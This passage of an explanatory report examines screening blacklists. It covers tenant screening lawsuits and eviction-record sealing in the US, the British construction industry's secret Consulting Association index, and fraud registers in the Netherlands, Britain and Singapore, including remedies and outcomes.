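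The two agencies alleged that TransUnion's unit had listed some eviction cases more than once, misreported or omitted their outcomes, and included cases that courts had sealed from public view. TransUnion's credit bureau had by then dropped civil judgments, but another part of the group was still selling eviction records to landlords.

Each of these cases ended with a company promising to follow reasonable procedures, which the law already required. None of the settlements included a published audit comparing errors before and after, so it isn't possible to tell how much the reports improved.

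### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, received an email saying that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. She had a housing voucher, through which a public agency pays part of a low-income tenant's rent directly to the landlord. In May 2022 she and another voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent and the property manager that had used its score.

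SafeRent's score relied heavily on credit history and eviction data but ignored vouchers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. Vouchers cover more than 73% of the rent on average, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Cohen Milstein. At 73%, a tenant in a $2,000 flat would owe about $540 a month, and the landlord would receive the rest from the housing agency even if the tenant had old credit card debts. Without relying on any error in their records, the plaintiffs argued that the score had a disparate impact, meaning that it harmed one group more than others, whether or not anybody intended this, partly because Black and Hispanic people have lower credit scores on average.

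SafeRent replied that the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, didn't apply to it because it doesn't rent out homes. In July 2023 the judge rejected this argument and let the discrimination claims continue. The ruling matters to people harmed by a score based on accurate records. Disputing an accurate credit card debt won't remove it, but they can challenge its use to predict whether they'll pay a rent that a housing voucher mostly covers.

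SafeRent settled in 2024 without admitting fault and maintains that its scores are lawful. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) required it to pay up to $2.275 million, with $1.175 million for the tenants, less the cost of running the settlement, and up to $1.1 million for their lawyers. The judge awarded the lawyers the full $1.1 million.

The agreement also restricts SafeRent's products for five years. The company sells one version of its score for affordable housing and others for the general market. Customers using the affordable housing version no longer get a tenant score or an accept/decline recommendation, only the underlying information. Customers using the other versions get a score only if they certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher. SafeRent can resume scoring voucher holders if the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, finds the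 scores valid for that purpose.

These terms leave some gaps. SafeRent may still supply an ordinary credit score from another company, such as FICO, although differences in credit history were central to the complaint. It doesn't have to investigate whether the landlord's certification is true. Landlords can still see old debts and eviction filings, and So's experiment suggests that many will refuse people because of the filings.

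Little is known about compliance with the settlement. Its five years had to start by March 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) keeps the case open to enforcement throughout. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse recorded no further developments as of May 2025 and presumed that the settlement was still in force. The absence of court disputes could mean full compliance, or that nobody is checking. The agreement doesn't require SafeRent to publish how many voucher holders get flats, so even full compliance might leave no evidence of whether they are better off.

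### Banning the use of eviction records, or sealing them

Since 2019, New York has barred landlords from refusing a tenant because of a past or pending housing case. If a landlord orders a screening report or looks up the court records and then refuses the applicant, the law presumes that the case was the reason unless the landlord shows otherwise. The same reform stopped the state's courts from selling their housing data in bulk.

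The presumption matters because landlords usually don't have to give the exact reason for a refusal and can say they found a better-qualified applicant. But only the state's attorney general can seek the law's penalties of $500 to $1,000 per violation, and a landlord can often give an applicant's income or credit score as the reason instead. No one seems to have reliably measured how many tenants the ban has helped.

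Since 2017, California has kept eviction records from reaching prospective landlords by closing court files to the public from the day of filing. The courts open a file only if the landlord who filed the case wins within 60 days. An earlier California law barred reporting companies from passing on cases that the landlord hadn't won, but a state appeals court struck it down in 1995 on free speech grounds because the companies were repeating information from public files. Closing the files avoids this free speech problem.

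Several other states have followed with similar laws. Colorado and Minnesota keep new eviction cases confidential until there is a judgment. Since May 2025, Massachusetts has let tenants ask a court to seal their records. More than a dozen state and local governments have passed sealing laws of some kind, according to Liao and colleagues, who measured the effects of one in Illinois.

In May 2021, Illinois passed a law sealing eviction cases filed from March 2020 to March 2022. Courts therefore had to seal the earlier cases after they had been public, but could seal the later ones on the day of filing. Liao and colleagues obtained the sealed files for Cook County and searched for the cases in the database of a company that sells Illinois court records for background checks. The database still contained more than 96% of the cases that had been public before they were sealed. It contained fewer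 than 6% of the cases sealed at filing, nearly all from the first weeks, before the courts had fully adopted the new procedure.

A court order deleted the flag at its source, but almost every copy survived. Massachusetts seals records on request, after they have been public, so copies may survive there too unless screening companies keep removing sealed cases. For this reason, Upturn recommends sealing records automatically when a case is filed.

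Liao and colleagues studied how public eviction records affect tenants by comparing people whose landlords filed for eviction in the last four months that records were sealed with people whose landlords filed in the four months after sealing ended on 1 April 2022. They tracked both groups through address histories and used earlier years to test for ordinary seasonal differences.

| Within a year of the filing | Sealed | Public |
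| --- | --- | --- |
| Moved home | about 29% | about 35% |
| Lived doubled up with an existing household | about 19% | about 22% |

By the second year, the difference in moves was no larger than the season alone would explain. Living doubled up, usually with relatives or friends, remained somewhat more common, which suggests that tenants with a public record found it harder to get their own lease. There was no effect on the use of homelessness services. Changes in credit were measured too imprecisely to conclude much.

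These effects are smaller than "Scarlet E", the campaigners' term for an eviction record, would suggest. But the averages include many tenants who did not move, and a record does most harm to someone who has to find a new home. The researchers could also match only a quarter of the tenants to an address history, and tenants whose addresses are hard to trace may have the least stable housing.

### What landlords say

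Landlords argue that a flat is their property, that a tenant who stops paying can cost them months of rent, and that court records are public for good reason. They also warn that hiding eviction records will lead to higher rents or larger deposits for everyone, because, as with deleted credit flags, applicants with records can't be told apart from those without. Some landlords may avoid whole groups they suspect of having records. Black renters are fewer than one in five renters but face more than half of eviction filings, so Black applicants with no record could lose out.

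The Illinois study can't settle this objection. Liao and colleagues point out that a temporary law gave landlords little reason to change how they chose tenants, and that a permanent one would be a better test. Some research on banning employers' credit checks found that Black job seekers did worse afterwards, which is a reason to take the risk seriously.

The objection is much stronger for judgments than for filings, though. A landlord loses little by not seeing a dismissed case if it reveals little about the tenant, and So argues that filings mostly reflect landlords' own reasons for going to court. None of these studies measured how well an old filing predicts unpaid rent, which is the evidence landlords would need to produce. Landlords also keep another source of warnings, because unpaid rent that goes to a debt collector can still appear on a credit report.

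Sealing eviction cases until the landlord wins a judgment therefore seems the best compromise, since it protects tenants who won or settled and still warns landlords about those who lost. California's 60-day limit is harder to defend because it also hides the records of tenants who lost after more than 60 days.

### Federal retreat and state rules in 2026

*The Scarlet E* (Benfer, July 2026) still found few limits in the United States on who can see eviction records or for how long. Federal law stops screening companies from reporting them after seven years, but courts and private databases can keep them longer, sometimes permanently, according to *Limiting Public Access to Eviction Records* (Network for Public Health Law, 2025).

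Federal protection has weakened since the TransUnion case. The CFPB's guidance against matching people by name alone was aimed partly at tenant screening, but the agency withdrew it in May 2025.

The federal housing department (HUD) supported the plaintiffs' position in the SafeRent case in 2023. In early 2026 it proposed to drop its rules on disparate impact, and the National Low Income Housing Coalition objected (NLIHC, 2026). The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, so tenants could still bring them without HUD's rules, though with less help from the government.

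Under HUD guidance (2025), local agencies that enforce housing law with the department's support also risk losing their federal certification if the local law they apply protects people on grounds the federal Act doesn't cover, such as criminal records or source of income. Source-of-income protections usually cover housing vouchers, and Massachusetts' protection of voucher holders was the basis for one of the two groups of tenants in the SafeRent settlement.

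In October 2025, the CFPB interpreted federal law as overriding state rules on credit reporting, which threatens state laws that govern what screening companies may report. State laws on eviction records are less exposed. New York's ban applies to landlords and California's sealing law applies to the state's own courts, so neither depends on regulating the reports.

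## The British construction industry's secret list of workers

From 1993 to 2009, some 40 British construction firms checked job applicants against a card index of about 3,200 people and kept its existence secret. Many of those people were trade unionists or had complained about safety. A small body called the Consulting Association, run by Ian Kerr, operated the index. An American tenant who suspects that landlords are rejecting them over an old eviction case can usually look up the case at the courthouse, but British building workers had no similar way to check the index.

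### From the Economic League to the Consulting Association

The list predated its operator. The Economic League had kept files on alleged left-wing activists since 1919. After a national strike in the early 1970s, construction firms in the League formed the Services Group to pool information on workers. Newspapers exposed the League around 1989, MPs reported on it in 1991, and it closed in 1993.

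Some of the firms set up the Consulting Association in the year the League closed. The builder Sir Robert McAlpine lent it £10,000 to buy the League's construction cards and paid another £10,000 towards its starting costs. Kerr, who had worked for the League since 1969, became chief officer. This history comes from the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013), a report by MPs, and from an agreed High Court statement that the GMB union reprinted in *Apology for blacklisted workers* (2016). Public exposure had closed the League, but its data stayed in use. Similarly, a private database kept storing Illinois eviction cases that courts had ordered sealed.

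### How a check worked

A firm faxed Kerr the names of people it was considering hiring, and he checked them against an alphabetical index. Usually he phoned back to say that everyone was clear. If someone had a card, he told the clerk only that everyone except that person was clear. He then passed the contents of the card to the firm's "main contact", normally a senior personnel manager. The faxed lists were sent for destruction at the end of the day.

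The Register (2009) reports that the service cost £3,000 a year plus £2.20 per name, and that firms paid £478,937 in total between April 2006 and February 2009. Skanska, one of the heaviest users, estimated from its invoices that it had checked about 66,000 names.

The firms supplied information to the list as well as using it. Each had a code number, which Kerr wrote at the end of an entry to show its source. The operator could therefore trace every flag to the firm that supplied it, which would have made errors easy to investigate if anyone had been able to report one.

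### What the cards said

Ian Davidson, the Labour MP who chaired the committee, read about a fifth of the cards and published anonymous extracts. One worker had shown "signs of militancy over safety", another had been "elected safety rep on site", and a third had raised health and safety problems with the site manager. Some cards read only "Do not touch!!" One recorded a rumour about a man's girlfriend and marriages of convenience. Several recorded that an electricians' union had advised against the person, so some of the flags apparently came from union officials.

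Davidson chose the extracts, so they can't establish what share of the cards concerned safety or union work, but they show how weak some of the evidence was. One card attributed details to a man's son but included a note that there was no proof he had one. Another recorded that "no firm link can be made" with the people it named. Kerr's index could produce both wrongful entries and false matches, and the firms later admitted that nobody had effectively verified the information.

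The cards also recorded refusals to hire. One man had worked on London's Jubilee Line extension during a dispute in the late 1990s, and his card described him as "not in front line of action". It also listed seven companies that had not employed him between 2001 and 2008. The next firm to ask would have heard about seven rejections, all of which may have resulted from the same remark.

Balfour Beatty, another large user, told the MPs that it had suffered "huge amounts of disruption" from unlawful acts on its sites. A few cards describe conduct that could reasonably worry an employer, such as taking part in a violent picket. But this can't justify listing safety representatives, and a firm worried about violence could have asked applicants about it openly.

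Kerr argued that the index wasn't a blacklist because each firm made its own decision. Some firms did hire people with cards. In 2005 a company decided to "note and monitor" one flagged man, who kept his chance of work only because a project manager happened to vouch for him as one of his best workers. The committee still dismissed Kerr's argument as "evasive wordplay".

### Rights that nobody could use

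Workers already had rights on paper. The Data Protection Act 1998 let people ask an organisation for the records it held on them and have false ones corrected. Employment law also forbade employers to refuse someone a job because of union membership, a lawyer told Out-Law, a legal news site, in 2009.

Workers could use the first right only if they knew whom to ask, and Kerr had not registered with the data protection regulator. The second required evidence of why a firm had refused to hire them. Building workers change jobs whenever a project ends, so a run of refusals could look like bad luck. Secrecy also made it impossible to enforce any retention limit, and some of the information dated from the 1970s.

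Dave Smith, an engineer and union safety representative, couldn't find work in the industry after 2001. In 2009 he learned what he believed to be the reason, after a newspaper article about blacklisting had led the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to Kerr's office in Droitwich. The ICO searched the office on 23 February and seized the index.

The ICO then had to tell thousands of people about the list. It publicised the raid and waited for them to get in touch. About 2,400 people phoned, 620 of them wrote in as possible matches, and the ICO positively identified 198. Four years after the raid, this method had reached about 6% of the people on the list. The deputy commissioner told MPs that many of the addresses were out of date, so writing to everyone would have been a poor use of resources. Old addresses did make people harder to reach, but the list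 also held many birth dates and National Insurance numbers, which could be compared with union membership records. The ICO later began matching records with two unions, and it eventually wrote to people to tell them they were on the list.

The ICO's own investigator estimated that it also left behind 90% to 95% of the papers in the office. These included files on environmental activists, which were later destroyed. The activists' names survive, but nobody can now show them what the files said.

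### What each remedy paid, and how long it took

| Remedy | Time after the raid | Who got money | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prosecution of Kerr | 5 months | Nobody on the list | £5,000 fine, plus £1,187 costs |
| Ban on blacklists | 1 year | Nobody, for past listing | At least £5,000 for a successful future claim |
| Firms' compensation scheme | Opened after 5 years | 149 people in its first eight months | £4,000 to £100,000 each |
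| Smith's employment claim | 6 years | Nobody | Nothing |
| High Court settlement | 7 years | 771 people | £10,000 to £200,000 each |

Kerr pleaded guilty to failing to register as a data controller. His fine was about 1% of what the firms had paid for his service in its last three years, and McAlpine paid it for him. The ICO ordered 14 companies to stop using the list but prosecuted none of them.

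Out-Law's lawyer had pointed out that compiling such a list might break no law except the Data Protection Act. The government then closed this gap with *The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010* (2010), which made it unlawful to compile, use, sell or supply a "prohibited list". A list is prohibited if it contains details of union members or activists and is meant to help employers or employment agencies discriminate against them.

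People can complain to an employment tribunal if, because of such a list, a firm refuses them a job, an agency refuses them its services, or their employer dismisses or mistreats them. Trade unions can bring claims too, according to Ius Laboris (2010), an alliance of employment law firms. Any compensation the tribunal awards is at least £5,000. The normal time limit is three months from the refusal or mistreatment, though a tribunal can accept a late claim if it thinks that fair.

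The Regulations also shift part of the burden of proof to the employer. If the facts could lead a tribunal to conclude that an employer used a prohibited list, the tribunal must find that it did unless the employer shows otherwise. But the worker still has to produce those facts, and a rejected applicant usually has no evidence beyond the rejection. Neither the operator nor the employer has to tell people that they are listed.

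### Why Dave Smith lost

Smith sued under the older law, because the firms had passed on information about him long before 2010. The last entry on his file was nine years old, so his first obstacle was the time limit. Garden Court Chambers' *David Renton appears for blacklisted construction worker* (2011) reports that the tribunal let him proceed. This matters for any secret list, because people may not learn they are on it until the time limit has passed.

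By the time of the full hearing, Carillion, the main defendant, had accepted that Mowlem, a builder it had since bought, gave the Consulting Association information about Smith between 1997 and 1999. It also accepted that Mowlem did this to penalise him for union and safety work, and that this harmed him.

Smith still lost, because an employment agency had supplied him to Mowlem. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Smith v Carillion (JM) Ltd & Anor* (2015), he had an office on Mowlem's site, managed its staff and signed documents as "Dave Smith, Mowlem". But the agency paid him, and he had no contract with Mowlem. A court can infer a contract only if one is needed to explain the facts, and here an ordinary agency arrangement explained them.

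Smith's claim might have failed even if he had had a contract. In the late 1990s, the law protected only employees from mistreatment over union or safety work, and Smith accepted that he wasn't one. Parliament extended the union protection to a wider group of workers in 2004, but hadn't extended the safety protection. Smith's lawyers also relied on the Human Rights Act, but it came into force only in October 2000, after the disclosures Carillion had admitted.

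According to Garden Court Chambers' *UK government joins Court of Appeal test case as intervener* (2015), the original tribunal said that Smith had "suffered a genuine injustice" and regretted having no remedy to give him. The lack of a remedy affected many other workers. Skanska told MPs that it had used Kerr's checks mainly on subcontractors' workers, so the people it checked most were those least able to sue it under employment law.

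### The firms' scheme and the High Court claims

Eight of the firms opened their own compensation scheme in July 2014. Applicants could choose between a fast track with fixed sums and a full review of their case, according to Construction Enquirer's *Blacklisting compensation payouts capped at £100,000* (2014). Payments started at £4,000 for people on whom the Consulting Association held only basic information, and larger sums required proof of lost earnings. The firms also paid for applicants' legal advice. By 20 March 2015, the scheme had received 233 eligible applications and paid 149 people, the firms said in The Construction Index's *Blacklisters respond to MPs' criticism* (2015).

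The firms launched the scheme even though talks with the unions had broken down over money. The Scottish Affairs Committee accused the firms of implying that the unions had agreed and called the scheme an "act of bad faith", according to UK Parliament's summary of the committee's final report (2015). The committee also objected that people suing in the High Court couldn't apply, but it acknowledged that the other firms known to have used the list had done less.

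The scheme was much faster than a lawsuit and accepted people who couldn't prove any loss. These were large advantages for someone whose card recorded almost nothing. But applicants had to negotiate from a set of options that the firms had written, and those who sued seem to have done considerably better. The comparison isn't exact, since people with stronger cases were probably more likely to sue.

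The High Court claimants avoided Smith's problem by suing over the information instead of the employment relationship. They accused the firms of conspiracy, defamation, misuse of private and confidential information, and breaches of data protection law. None of these claims requires a contract with the firm that passed on the flag. American credit reporting law, by contrast, shields bureaus and contributors from most defamation and privacy claims.

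The firms denied liability until October 2015, when they made wide-ranging admissions. They settled in the spring of 2016, just before an 11-week trial of 17 test cases that was due to start on 9 May, according to Devereux Chambers' *Long running legal battle in construction industry ends*. In court, they apologised for the lost jobs and the distress, and conceded that the system's essential failings were its secrecy and the content of its records.

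The total compensation is less certain than the number of claimants. Hazards (2016), a workplace safety magazine, estimates it at £50 million for 771 people, or about £65,000 each, plus legal fees of around £25 million. But three unions announced sums that averaged only about £47,000 each: Unite obtained £10.4 million for 256 people, UCATT £8.9 million for 156, and GMB £5.4 million for 116. For the total to reach £50 million, the other 243 claimants would have had to receive an average of £104,000. If they received the same average as the union members, the total was about £36 million. Building's *Protestors disrupt proceedings as contractors make “sincere and unreserved” apology in court* gives only a lower limit of £25 million.

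Most people on the list probably received no compensation. The 771 claimants were 24% of the 3,213 names. The share rises to 31% if it includes all 233 eligible applicants to the firms' scheme, some of whom were still waiting in March 2015. A later settlement covered 53 more trade unionists. Some of the others may have died, moved abroad or never learned they were listed, and some may have lost no work.

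### Did the ban reduce harm?

The raid ended the Consulting Association's list, since the association closed a year before the ban in the 2010 Regulations took effect. Balfour Beatty's manager told MPs that the company would eventually have changed without the raid, but when asked for evidence, he replied, "There is no evidence of that".

Nobody seems to have published how many claims have been made under the Regulations or how many succeeded. A low number would be hard to interpret, because firms may have stopped using blacklists or workers may be as unaware of them as Smith was before 2009.

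There have been allegations of later blacklisting. An official of the union Unite told the committee she was certain that Balfour Beatty's engineering business would never rehire a particular union member. If she was right, this was victimisation, but a firm doesn't need a shared list to refuse a worker it already knows. UK Parliament's *Blacklist the Blacklisters, say Scottish Affairs Committee* quotes the committee's chair as saying in March 2014 that the committee had heard evidence that blacklisting was "still going on in some areas". The government pointed to a lack of evidence of current blacklisting, and Unite's *Government has not learned the lessons of the blacklisting scandals* attacked its response.

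In its final report in 2015, the committee said that only a public inquiry could establish whether the practice continued. It wanted an inquiry partly because of allegations that the police and security services had been involved. It also asked for a statutory code of practice because it didn't trust the industry to reform itself.

The settlement may have deterred firms more than the ban did. Including legal costs, it was worth about £75 million by GMB's estimate, more than 150 times what all the firms had paid the Consulting Association in its last three years. Even the lower estimates would make the list a very bad bargain. But the firms paid only because a newspaper and a regulator found the list, and a firm confident of keeping the next one secret might give the settlement little weight.

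### Lists made by algorithms and the 2025 Act

The *Employment Rights Act 2025*, which became law on 18 December 2025, gives ministers wider powers to make regulations about blacklists. According to Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections*, the measures will cover lists created by predictive technology, lists compiled by third parties, and lists that employers use to discriminate even if they weren't compiled for that purpose.

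The first of these would address a weakness in the 2010 definition, which requires a prohibited list to contain details of people who are or have been union members or activists. A hiring tool could use applicants' past employers and home addresses to score how likely they are to organise a strike, without recording whether anyone has ever joined a union. Its ranking might then not be a prohibited list. The AI profiles at issue in the American lawsuit against Eightfold also rely on inference, though that case isn't about unions.

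The second change concerns a list's purpose. A contractor might log safety complaints to prevent accidents, and a recruiter might later use the log to reject the people who complained. Under the 2010 rules, the contractor could say it had compiled the log for a good reason. Kerr made a similar argument when he told MPs that his service existed to bring names to firms' attention, not to help them refuse people. If the test under the new regulations is how an employer uses a list, that argument will matter much less.

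The Act's blacklist measures do not protect applicants yet. Brightmine reports that the government plans to bring them into effect in 2027. *The Employment Rights Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought many other parts of the Act into force, including protection from dismissal for taking industrial action, which has applied since 18 February 2026 and helps people who already have a job. In late 2026, an applicant who suspects a blacklist still has to rely on the 2010 Regulations and general data protection law.

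The planned changes still cover only blacklisting connected to trade unions. Kerr's cards also recorded safety complaints, and his files extended to environmental activists, but a worker who reports asbestos and has no union connection would have to rely on other laws. None of the three changes that Brightmine lists would require anyone to tell applicants that a list or score exists. Smith could read his own card after the raid on Kerr's office, but software that calculates a score when someone applies may keep no equivalent record unless the regulations require employers to save one.

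## Bank registers of suspected fraudsters

Dutch banks and insurers check new customers in much the same two steps as the firms that used Ian Kerr's index, but published rules require them to tell people about a listing and offer an appeal.

The Nederlandse Vereniging van Banken's *Protocol Incidentenwaarschuwingssysteem Financiële Instellingen* (2026) contains the current rules for financial institutions' incident warning system, which the banking association wrote with four other trade bodies. The scheme grew out of cooperation that began in 1990. Like any Dutch list that shares data about crimes, it needs a licence from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority. The authority licensed more than 160 institutions in 2021, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Authorization for financial institutions to share info on fraud* (2021). NL Times reports that the authority can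 revoke the licence if a firm breaks the protocol.

### How a Dutch bank checks a name

Each institution keeps an incident register with a file on every case it investigates. A file may include evidence such as cash machine footage. An attached external register holds only identifying details, such as the person's name, address and date of birth. Other institutions can search the external register but not the incident register.

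BKR, a non-profit that also runs the country's main credit register, operates the search system that links the banks' external registers. Another foundation does this for insurers. Both only process the data, so each bank remains legally responsible for its own entries. BKR's *Maatschappelijk jaarverslag 2025* (2026) reports that more than 560,000 people obtained their credit records that year, but does not give the number of people in the fraud registers.

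A search returns only "hit" or "no hit". After a hit, an employee must check that the entry belongs to the applicant and then tell the bank's security department. That department asks the security department that made the entry to explain it, then advises the employee on what to do. The bank may use the entry in its decision only after reading that advice. The search system also alerts both security departments to every hit, so either can notice if an employee has refused someone without seeking advice.

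These steps guard against false matches and against firms treating a suspicion as fact once it has been passed on, a safeguard that TransUnion's terrorist alerts lacked. But the second bank hears only the first bank's account, so the phone call may not reveal that an entry is wrong. An applicant who passes the check can still be flagged afterward, because the system reports a "later hit" if another institution lists them within the next two months.

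### What a bank must prove

A bank must list someone externally if the case meets three conditions. The conduct must threaten a financial institution, its customers or staff, or the integrity of the sector. There must be sufficient evidence that the person was involved. The listing must also be proportionate: the need to warn other institutions must outweigh the harm to the person. A bank that doubts whether an entry is allowed must leave it out.

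For alleged crimes, the evidence must amount to more than a reasonable suspicion of guilt. Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, takes this to mean concrete facts that could support a criminal court's finding that the person committed the crime. The bank has to prove those facts, but it doesn't need a conviction or even a prosecution. The entry can stay even if prosecutors drop the case, but the bank must weigh the interests again if the person asks.

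The bank must record why both the decision to list someone and the length of the entry are proportionate. The protocol sets a limit of eight years but also calls eight years justified in principle because the incidents are so serious, so the maximum is in effect the starting point. Grounds for a shorter entry include being very young or having acted under threat.

Banks normally report crimes to the police, but the protocol lets them decide not to report a young, first-time money mule who lent an account to criminals without understanding the consequences, because a police record can make it hard to find work. The bank can still list that person, and if it does so without a police report, nobody outside the bank examines the evidence unless the person complains.

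### Notice, correction and liability

Banks must tell people about an entry no later than when they first share it. The letters can be quite specific. In Kifid's *Uitspraak 2021-0636* (2021), ABN AMRO wrote to a customer that €20,000 from fraud had arrived in the account on 28 April 2020, and that it would close the accounts in four weeks and keep the customer's data in its incident register for eight years. In Kifid's *Uitspraak 2025-0699* (2025), the bank wrote that it was making a four-year entry because of forged documents in a €5,000 credit application.

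A bank may withhold notice if that is necessary to prevent or investigate crime or to protect other people, but it must record why. If it still hasn't told the person when another institution's search produces a hit, it should tell them then. People can also ask whether they are listed, and the bank normally has a month to answer, or three months if the request is complex.

The bank logs every search that concerns a listed person for as long as the entry lasts. If it corrects or deletes the entry after a request, it must normally tell the institutions that received the data about the change, and tell the person who those institutions are if asked. American credit bureaus tell past recipients about such changes only on request.

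A Dutch contributor is liable for damage caused by an entry that breaks the protocol, and a list user is liable for damage caused by using an entry wrongly or disproportionately, unless the breach was not their fault. The protocol also relies on guarantees outside it of a basic bank account and basic health insurance, so a listing shouldn't cut anyone off from either.

### An alleged money mule in Venlo

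Kifid (2025) ruled on a typical case. At 17:46 on 5 October 2023, €1,990 arrived in a man's account at ABN AMRO. The money came from a customer of another bank who had fallen victim to spoofing, in which fraudsters pretend to be someone the victim trusts. Somebody checked the balance and, seconds later, withdrew €1,200 from a cash machine with the man's card, entering the right PIN at the first attempt. At 18:06 somebody used the banking app on his phone to send the other €790 to a third person.

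ABN AMRO blocked the account that evening and wrote to him the next day. On 18 October it told him that it was ending the relationship and had listed him for eight years.

The man said he was working in a shop in Venlo from 11:00 to 22:00, whereas the withdrawal took place in Tegelen. He said he had lost his card holder, which contained three bank cards and the PIN he used for all of them. He couldn't explain the app payments, since he still had his phone. He suggested that someone might have hacked it but offered no evidence.

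Kifid accepted the listing. It conceded that each event could be a coincidence, but found that together they fitted the pattern of a money mule. Parts of that pattern are weak evidence. For example, Kifid noted that mules often ask for a new card after the money has gone, but so do people who have really lost theirs. The man's alibi didn't help him, because mules commonly hand their cards to someone else, who collects the cash. The app payments are much stronger evidence, because a thief who finds a card holder doesn't get access to a phone the owner still has. The man had also changed his account of how he lost the card.

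Kifid nevertheless cut the external entry to six years. It classed his conduct as negligent money laundering, which is less blameworthy than a deliberate crime. He said the listing kept him from paying his tuition fees, but he had an account at another bank, and Kifid wasn't convinced. If the listing causes him specific problems later, he can ask the bank to reconsider its length. Kifid left the eight-year entry in ABN AMRO's internal register in place because only the bank's own group can see it.

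Kifid's ruling came 17 months after he complained. Even if it had found the entry wrong, he would already have spent about a fifth of the eight-year term on the register. He had also chosen a non-binding opinion, so he couldn't hold the bank to the result.

### How often do complaints succeed?

Neither Kifid nor the Dutch regulator seems to publish how many entries people challenge or get removed. Individual rulings show that successful challenges often succeed only in part. In Kifid's *Uitspraak Geschillencommissie Financiële Dienstverlening nr. 2021-0213* (2021), an alleged money mule at Rabobank with an eight-year entry won in part. Kifid (2024) let a bank list a customer who had hidden a student debt when applying for a mortgage, but told the bank to shorten the entry's duration.

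A customer won outright in Kifid's *Uitspraak 2022-0353* (2022). Police had found a hidden compartment in a van that the customer leased, and the finance company had put the customer in the external register.

Three rulings from 2026 went entirely against the customers. Kifid (2026) kept an eight-year entry for alleged refund fraud, in which a customer orders goods by credit card and then falsely reclaims the money. Kifid's *Uitspraak 2026-0651* (2026) kept eight-year entries for mortgage fraud, and Kifid's *Uitspraak 2026-0552* (2026) left another set of entries in place at full length. These cases are not a random sample, so they can't give a success rate or show that Kifid has become stricter.

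The protocol requires each institution to check its own compliance every two years, including how it sets the duration of entries. The reports go only to the institution and, on request, its trade association. The Dutch system therefore probably produces evidence of how many entries are wrong but does not publish it.

### Britain's National Fraud Database

In Britain, banks, lenders, insurers and phone companies share fraud cases through Cifas, a non-profit membership body that runs the National Fraud Database. People call its flags "Cifas markers", and a fraud marker usually stays on the database for six years. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports that members filed more than 444,000 cases in 2025, a record and 6% more than in 2024.

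In most of those cases, the person named is not the suspect. According to Fintech Intel, 72% involved identity fraud or account takeover, where a criminal uses someone else's details. In the other cases, about 124,000 in a year, the person named may be suspected of, for example, forging a document or lending out an account.

Cifas says its members prevented £2.4 billion in losses, or about £5,400 per case. The figure is hard to verify because nobody can observe what a refused applicant would have stolen. If an innocent person is refused a £5,000 loan because of a wrong marker, the refusal could count as £5,000 of fraud prevented under the same method.

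### Reasonable grounds and young money mules

The Cifas handbook sets the evidence standard. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6096637*, a decision about altered bank statements in a car finance application, lists the standard's main parts. The member must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime. The evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous", and the conduct must match one of the case types that Cifas defines.

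In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6276539*, about a mortgage application to Barclays, the ombudsman explained that a marker requires only "reasonable grounds for suspecting" fraud, not proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Dutch standard is higher, but the difference may be smaller in practice because the UK standard also requires rigorous evidence, which rules out a mere hunch.

The difference matters most for young people. A student might let an acquaintance use their account for a cut of the money, or because they believe a story about a friend whose card doesn't work. Either way, stolen money passes through the account and the bank closes it. The ombudsman expects a bank that records a marker to show that fraudulent money arrived and that the customer knew, or had reason to think, it was illegitimate, so an unwitting customer shouldn't get one.

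A six-year marker placed on an 18-year-old lasts until they are 24, and many people first need a phone contract, a rented home or a car loan during those years. The Dutch protocol lets a bank list a very young money mule for a shorter time. British decisions usually either leave the marker in place or remove it, so a young person who did something foolish but minor has less to gain from admitting it.

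### From the bank to Cifas to the ombudsman

British banks warn customers in application forms that they share fraud data, but a person may not learn of a particular marker until a problem arises. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6033027*, a man thought the lender NewDay had closed his credit card over a disputed payment and his credit score. In 2025 he discovered that NewDay had also filed a fraud marker against him. He said a roommate had made a false claim in his name. Anyone can ask Cifas for a free copy of the data it holds on them.

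A person disputing a marker first complains to the Cifas member that filed it. If the member refuses to remove it, the person can ask Cifas to review the case for free. If the member is a financial firm, the person can also take a free complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service. An investigator there gives a view, and either side can then ask for an ombudsman's decision, which binds the firm if the customer accepts it. In *DRN-5951161*, the ombudsman agreed with the investigator but for partly different reasons, so he or she issued a provisional decision for both sides to comment on before the final one.

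In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6094969*, a Halifax customer wanted the bank to refund what he had paid a company to support his complaint, but the investigator found in the bank's favour.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5946650* upheld a customer's complaint about a marker that Santander had filed over a loan application. The marker later caused him difficulty when he remortgaged his home. The ombudsman found that Santander had not been entitled to file it, ordered its removal and awarded him £200 for distress and inconvenience, which is less than even a slightly worse mortgage rate could cost within a few months.

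Victims of impersonation can fall outside the ombudsman's powers. In the Barclays case, the ombudsman reasoned that the man would not have been eligible to complain if he had not made or agreed to the application. He was eligible only because the ombudsman thought he had probably been involved. People who applied for credit and were refused are in a better position. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5854936*, the ombudsman accepted a complaint about a marker although the lender had declined the application for car finance. Someone with a marker from a phone company generally can't use the ombudsman, but can turn to the data protection regulator or the courts.

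The ombudsman doesn't appear to regularly publish a success rate for complaints about Cifas markers, and any such rate would not apply to all 124,000 cases.

### Singapore's COSMIC platform

Singapore's system is set out in a statute. On 1 April 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, launched COSMIC with six large banks: DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. MAS runs the platform, so COSMIC isn't a private list, but like those lists, it passes one bank's suspicions on to others.

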